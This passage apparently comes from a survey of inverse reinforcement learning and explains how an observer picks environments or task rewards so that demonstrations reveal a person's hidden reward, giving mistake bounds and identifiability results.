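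The algorithm computes how much each maze would shrink the set of possible rewards in the worst case, then picks the one with the largest reduction. This works well because an experiment never removes more from the set later than it would have removed earlier. If some adaptive strategy can achieve a certain reduction with n experiments, the algorithm comes close to that reduction using n times a logarithmic factor.

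Amin and Singh tested this approach on simulated 10 by 10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they found misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Results from several mazes were much more informative. However, the simulated agents had no habits and never took a wrong turn.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the observer also chooses environments one after another for an expert to act in. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which the observer asks for demonstrations in particular states. Choosing informative environments matters more when the expert is a human than when it is a simulated agent, because human demonstrations are harder to get.

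### Known rewards on top of hidden ones

Amin and colleagues study repeated tasks in which the person's hidden reward is added to a known task reward. The observer may be able to choose the task reward, the transitions or both. Rewards depend only on the state, as in the work of Amin and Singh.

If the observer can choose both, it gives the person two actions in every state, staying there forever or leaving for a reference state worth zero. The task reward for staying then works like a bonus, which the observer adjusts by bisection. Because each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state, the bisections again run in parallel. For hidden rewards between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine each reward to within 0.001, whether there are ten states or 10,000. This method also determines the scale of the rewards, which the gambles do not.

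It's more difficult if the observer can't choose the tasks. In this version, a learning program proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the program's policy falls short by more than ε. The program keeps an ellipsoid that contains the hidden reward, acts as if the reward were at its centre, and cuts the ellipsoid in half after each mistake. Amin and colleagues prove that it makes at most

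2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, where d is the number of states minus one. With ten states and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,280. They also show that tasks can arrive in an order that forces any method to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

Even with a limit on its mistakes, the program may never identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the program can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while learning nothing more about what the person wants. The reward is known for certain only once no possible task would lead the program to make another mistake.

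In the case closest to the bonus problem, the transitions are fixed and the observer chooses the task rewards. The observer can then identify the hidden reward only if the available policies differ enough in how often they visit each state. The patient's preference for summer, for example, can't be identified because every policy spends the same time in each season. When these frequencies vary in all directions, Amin and colleagues show that a sequence of on the order of d² log(d/ε) task rewards can identify the hidden reward. The precision depends on how diverse the policies are, and becomes very poor if they are nearly alike. The theorem shows only that a suitable sequence exists if the algorithm breaks ties in the right way.

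### Seeing only part of the policy

So far, the principal has seen what the agent would do in every state, but in practice it usually sees only what the agent does in the states it visits. In the example, a patient who always takes the pills is never ill, so the provider can't observe how that patient would behave when ill. It could find out by paying the patient to skip the pills when well, and then varying the bonuses for the weeks of illness that follow. This takes more time and money than observing a complete policy, and it makes the patient ill, which the provider may have good reasons to avoid.

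In a single run, a good policy can have a bad outcome by chance, so Amin and colleagues have the person judge each action instead of the total result. When the program takes an action that is worse than the best by more than ε, the person takes over from that state and shows what to do, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state. The program averages many such corrections before it updates its estimate. The limit on the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε when the program learns from complete policies, but like 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, when it learns from single runs. Making ε ten times smaller therefore raises the limit for single runs at least a hundredfold.
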